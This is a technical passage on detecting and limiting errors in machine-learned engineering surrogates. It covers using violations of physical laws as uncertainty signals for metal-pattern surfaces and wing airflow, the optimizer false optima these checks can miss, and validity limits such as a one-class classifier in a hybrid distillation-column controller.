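Xue, Ooi and colleagues, in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, tested this idea on frequency-selective surfaces, thin sheets with a repeating metal pattern that let some radio frequencies through and reflect others, here between 20 and 30 gigahertz. One tile of the pattern is 5.4 millimetres wide and has 18 × 18 cells, each either metal or empty. The researchers required the tile to look the same under every rotation and reflection of a square, which leaves 45 cells to choose and 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) possible designs. They simulated 10,000 random designs over about two months and trained a neural network on 8,000 of them.

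At each frequency the network predicts two complex numbers, the reflection coefficient R and the transmission coefficient T, which describe the reflected and transmitted waves relative to the incoming one. The electric field along the sheet must be the same on both sides. One side has the incoming and reflected waves and the other has only the transmitted wave, so

1 + R = T.

Training does not enforce the relation T = 1 + R. The researchers measured its violation as |Re T − Re R − 1| + |Im T − Im R|, where Re and Im are the real and imaginary parts.

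They compared the violation with a standard measure of uncertainty, the disagreement among an ensemble of ten networks trained from different starting weights. The table shows how well each measure ranked 1,000 held-out designs by the network's true error, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Predicted quantity | Violation of the law | Disagreement of ten networks |
|---|---|---|
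| Re R | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Im R | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Re T | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Im T | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The violation ranks errors about as well as the ensemble and needs one network instead of ten. The paper also reports earlier experiments in which simulating the 10% of test designs with the highest uncertainty cut the largest remaining error by 50–60%, while simulating a random 10% made almost no difference. All these designs were random, though, unlike those an optimizer chooses.

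### Using the violation in a search

Xue and colleagues then searched for designs with a particle swarm, a population of designs that move towards good ones found earlier. The two targets were a band-stop surface, which blocks a range of frequencies, and a band-pass surface, which transmits a range. A run succeeded if it found a design whose transmission, according to the high-fidelity solver, differed from the target by less than 0.1 on average. They ran the search 100 times for each variant, with 30 steps per run.

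| What guided the swarm | Band-stop successes | Band-pass successes | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, with a shared best design | 10% | 0% | 35 s |
| Surrogate, without a shared best design | 28% | 99% | 36 s |
| Violation alone | 23% | 96% | 108 s |
| Ensemble disagreement alone | 24% | 99% | 390 s |
| High-fidelity solver throughout | 79% | 100% | 1,419 s |
| Mixed scheme with violation | 45% | 100% | 158 s |
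| Mixed scheme with ensemble disagreement | 52% | 100% | 444 s |

The plain search draws every member of the swarm towards the best-predicted design so far. Most runs converged on designs with a predicted mismatch below 0.05, but the solver found much larger mismatches, so these were false optima. Removing the shared best design fixed the band-pass search and nearly tripled the success rate for band-stop. Some of that gain may come from checking more distinct designs. The researchers ran the solver after the search, on the top design from each step, and in the plain search this was often the same design again.

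Guiding the swarm by violation alone did not help. Each member moved towards the designs with the largest violations it had found, to explore where the surrogate was probably wrong. The band-stop success rate was 23%, against 28% for a swarm that followed the surrogate's predictions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The improvement came with the mixed scheme, which runs the high-fidelity solver on one design at every step and uses the results during the search. For the first ten steps, the swarm moves towards large violations. For the remaining 20, it moves towards the designs already checked, most strongly towards those closest to the target. If two steps pass without a better checked design, the swarm moves towards large violations again until a better design is found. The solver always checks the design with the best prediction, not the one with the largest violation,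 so the violation only affects where the swarm explores.

On the band-stop target, the mixed scheme succeeded in 45% of runs, and the difference from 28% is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But Xue and colleagues did not test a mixed scheme without an uncertainty signal, so all of the gain could come from feeding the checks back into the search. Only the ensemble version reached the success rate of "over 50%" given in the paper's abstract.

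The mixed scheme took a ninth of the time of a search that used the solver throughout. Per successful band-stop run, it was about five times faster, at about 350 seconds against 1,800. An engineer could also repeat the simple search. Two independent runs without a shared best design would include at least one success 48% of the time (1 − 0.72² = 0.48), but they would need 60 checks instead of 30. Repeating the search is worthwhile when a check takes seconds, but not when it takes hours, as it did for Yeh's power modules.

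The band-pass target was too easy to show differences among the better methods. Many of the 10,000 random designs came close to it, while most missed the band-stop target by about 0.3.

### Wrong predictions that obey the law

Suppose a surrogate predicts a reflection R of −0.9 and a transmission T of 0.1, while the true values are −0.2 and 0.8. The prediction satisfies the law 1 + R = T even though both values are too low by 0.7. The true values also satisfy the law, so the violation equals the error in T minus the error in R, and equal errors cancel. The violation is a useful signal only because a network that predicts R and T separately usually gets them wrong by different amounts.

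Checking a second law does not necessarily help. A sheet that absorbs no energy must also satisfy |R|² + |T|² = 1. If the predicted coefficients both have an imaginary part of 0.3 and the true ones 0.4, both pairs can satisfy both laws even though the surrogate predicts that the sheet blocks 90% of the power and it actually lets 80% through. For a band-stop target, this is a false optimum that checking both laws would not detect. An optimizer that steered away from large violations would make such cases more common, since it would favour designs whose errors cancel.

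Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, studied the same idea for airflow around wing sections. Their surrogates predict the air's velocity and pressure on a grid, and the violation is how far these predictions are from satisfying the averaged equations of fluid flow. The rank correlation between violation and error was 0.40, 0.61 and 0.85 for three network designs. They think the highest figure is partly due to that network's errors varying more, which makes them easier to rank.

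The measure was still useful. With the 0.61 design and predictions averaged over five networks, discarding the 10% of wings with the largest violations reduced the average error by 67% as much as discarding the 10% with the largest true errors would have. Also using the networks' disagreement raised this to 91%. Computing the violation took about a millisecond, while running the five networks took about ten seconds. Outside the training data, where an optimizer is likely to go, the correlation for the weakest network design was 0.75 at unfamiliar Reynolds numbers but only 0.31 at unfamiliar angles between wing and wind.

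Checking predictions against the flow equations misses some errors too. A uniform stream, in which the air passes straight through as if the wing were not there, satisfies the equations exactly. It also exerts no drag, so an optimizer minimizing drag would rate this wrong prediction as ideal. Checking that the air is at rest against the wing's surface would expose this error, but not every smooth, plausible and wrong flow.

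Even the correct flow does not exactly satisfy the equations as Jabbary and Ghanavati compute them, because their grid is coarse and they leave out a small turbulence term. Reducing the violation of these equations can therefore make a prediction worse. In one test, three steps of a learned correction reduced the squared velocity error from 3.92 to 2.29 while the violation rose from 0.11 to 0.54.

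In some problems a large error barely changes the violation. Take a mass on a spring, pushed back and forth by a force of 0.01, with the equation

(k − mω²)·x = 0.01,

where k is the stiffness, m the mass, ω the frequency of the push and x the amplitude. Let k = 1. In design A, mω² is 0.5, so the true amplitude is 0.02. A surrogate that predicts 0.05 breaks the equation by 0.015. In design B, mω² is 0.999, close to resonance, and the true amplitude is 10. A surrogate that predicts no movement at all breaks the equation by only 0.01. Ranked by violation, design A looks like the worse prediction, although the error in B is more than 300 times larger. An optimizer looking for low vibration would choose B.

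Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state this for equations in general in *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers*. A prediction that violates an equation by at most ε can still be wrong by ε/σ, where σ is the smallest rate at which the violation grows with the error. In the spring example, σ is 0.001 for design B. High-frequency waves and low-viscosity flow also have small σ. In such problems, methods that adjust each prediction to reduce its violation made the violation small but left large errors.

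Jiang and colleagues instead give the violation to a network as an input and train it to correct the prediction. This was the most accurate method in most of their tests. On wings, though, Jabbary and Ghanavati found that a correction network did as well or slightly better when they replaced that input with zeros. So it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the violation and how much from having a second network.

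A statistical guarantee on the size of a physics violation does not bound the surrogate's error. *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) derives error bars from violations without simulation data, but its guarantee covers only the size of the violation. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) likewise notes that violations give no statistically meaningful bound on the true error.

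Jabbary and Ghanavati set the width of their error bands using the true errors on 100 simulated wings. The bands then contained about 90% of the errors on other wings, as intended. This coverage is guaranteed only if the new wings come from the same distribution as the calibration wings, so the guarantee doesn't extend to wings chosen by an optimizer.

The violation can also help choose training data. *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning* (2026) uses it to decide which simulations to run next. If an error goes undetected there, the engineer only misses a useful simulation. An undetected error is more serious when the engineer skips the final check because the violation is small.

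### Imposing a law or using it as a warning

An engineer could build the sheet's law into the surrogate by predicting only R and computing T as 1 + R. The violation would then be zero for every design, including the false optima, so it would no longer reveal errors. For each law, the engineer therefore has to choose between building it into the surrogate and using it to detect errors.

*Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators* (2026) studied networks that imitate weather and climate models. A final step corrected each output so that the moisture budget balanced exactly. The uncorrected rainfall developed a large low bias, but the usual conservation check did not detect it because every corrected output passed.

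The paper traces the problem to training on the corrected output. If the raw rainfall is half what it should be and the correction doubles it, the training error is the same as if the raw rainfall had been right, so training does not remove the bias. Checking the raw output would have exposed it. But because this training does not constrain the scale of the raw output, the amount by which that output violates the physical law may differ from the error in the final prediction.

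Violations of physical laws still indicate error in a model trained with a soft constraint, but less reliably. Jabbary and Ghanavati trained one network design with and without a penalty for breaking the flow equations. The correlation between violation and error was 0.40 with the penalty and 0.61 without it. The network without the penalty predicted the surrounding flow more accurately, but its squared error in the pressure on the wing's surface was twice as large. Some violation remains to measure because penalties do not make the laws hold exactly, as *Metadevices that compute* (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, 2026) points out for Maxwell's equations.

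Imposing a physical law can still be better than only checking for violations, because a constraint can correct errors that a warning would only flag. *Physics-Constrained Adaptive Flow Matching for Climate Downscaling* (2026) adds conservation constraints to a model that turns coarse climate data into detailed maps. The constraints did not change accuracy in regions like those in the training data, but in unseen regions they corrected systematic biases and were the main reason the model still worked.

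When several laws apply, an engineer can impose some and treat violations of the others as warnings. In the reactor, the mass balance can be a hard constraint and the equilibrium limit a check on the result, since the equilibrium limit rules out some yields that the mass balance allows.

A physical law used to flag exploitation should also hold closely for the real equipment. If a reactor leaks, an accurate surrogate breaks a mass balance that ignores the leak, and the engineer would check good predictions unnecessarily.

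### Keeping the optimizer where the data are

Many false optima that obey the physical laws lie far from the training data, and an engineer can detect that from the design alone. A validity limit constrains the optimizer to the region the data cover. The simplest version gives each setting its own lower and upper bound, but these bounds can enclose large areas with no data. If all the hot reactor runs were short and all the long runs were cool, separate bounds on temperature and time would still allow a long, hot run that nobody has tried.

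The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the data. It would exclude the long, hot run. But if the plant has operated only near 310 and 350 kelvin, the hull also includes 330 kelvin, where there are no data.

A one-class classifier can leave out such gaps. It learns a boundary around the data from examples of valid points only. The usual form, a support vector machine, computes

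f(x) = Σ αᵢ·exp(−a·‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ,

where the xᵢ are training points, a sets how quickly each point's influence fades with distance, and training determines the weights αᵢ and the threshold ρ. The function is positive close to the data and negative far away, so the optimizer must keep f(x) ≥ 0. If a is large enough, the region splits into separate parts around 310 and 350 kelvin.

Validity limits do not suit every problem. Each cell of the metal surfaces is either 0 or 1, so every pattern is a corner of a 45-dimensional cube. No corner of a cube lies in the convex hull of other corners, so a hull around the 10,000 simulated patterns would exclude every new one. Validity limits also do not prevent model errors within the region the data cover, as Dake and colleagues found with their vinyl acetate models.

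For a grey-box model, the limit only has to cover the inputs of the learned part, because the physical equations do not depend on where the data are. This follows from Schuppert's result on how far hybrid models can extrapolate. In the example of three reactors in a row, each temperature can be scaled so that 0 is the usual value and 1 is the highest tried. If the engineer raised one temperature at a time, the convex hull of the runs contains only combinations that add up to 1 or less, which is a sixth of all combinations with each temperature between 0 and 1. A black-box model would have to stay within that sixth. The grey-box model needs only a limit on each reactor's own temperature, which allows every combination.

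The saving depends on the engineer listing the right inputs. If a by-product of the first reactor poisons the second catalyst, a limit on the second reactor's settings alone would allow combinations where the learned rate is wrong.

### A limit that widens with new data

Instead of keeping the optimizer inside the limit, an engineer can switch off the learned part outside it. Elsheikh, Ortmanns and colleagues (2023), in *Control of an Industrial Distillation Column Using a Hybrid Model*, did this for a column that recovers solvent and water from the leftover liquid of batch processes. Their physical model has mass balances for every stage of the column but no energy balances, and it assumes that the amount of liquid on each stage is constant. A neural network adds a correction for the errors in two of the predicted concentrations:

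prediction = physical model + η·correction.

The weight η is close to 1 where a one-class classifier places the inputs within the training data, and falls smoothly to almost 0 just outside. The classifier uses only the feed rate and the flows that the controller adjusts, which are the inputs that affect the correction most.

The controller uses this model to plan the next few adjustments, makes the first one, then plans again. Elsheikh and colleagues tested it on a detailed simulation of the industrial column, in which the feed rate dropped by about 40% after 2.6 hours, to a level outside the training data. The weight fell to almost zero, so the controller behaved like one with only the physical model, which took around three hours to bring the solvent back to its target concentration. A controller that kept using the full correction was much faster. The correction was still accurate outside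 the training data, so the limit had made the controller too cautious.

The controller can therefore widen the limit. Whenever the weight has been below 0.99 for four time steps, the controller compares the learned correction's prediction of the physical model's error over those steps with a prediction that the error stayed at its starting value. If the correction is more accurate, the controller retrains the classifier with the recent data included, which extends the limit to the new region. After the drop in feed, this controller followed the solvent target better than the one with a fixed limit, and both kept the waste stream within its specification.

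When the physical model omits a loss, as in the yield example, stopping the optimizer at the edge of the data is safer than switching off the correction there. The distillation controller was less likely to exploit such an omission because it followed set targets rather than maximizing a prediction.

The rule for widening the limit also suits a process that keeps changing. If the column runs steadily at a new setting, the physical model's error barely changes, so the learned correction can hardly beat the assumption that the error stays constant. The limit would not widen even if the correction were accurate. An optimizer looking for the best steady settings would need a different test, such as whether the correction predicted the error at a new setting before the plant moved there.
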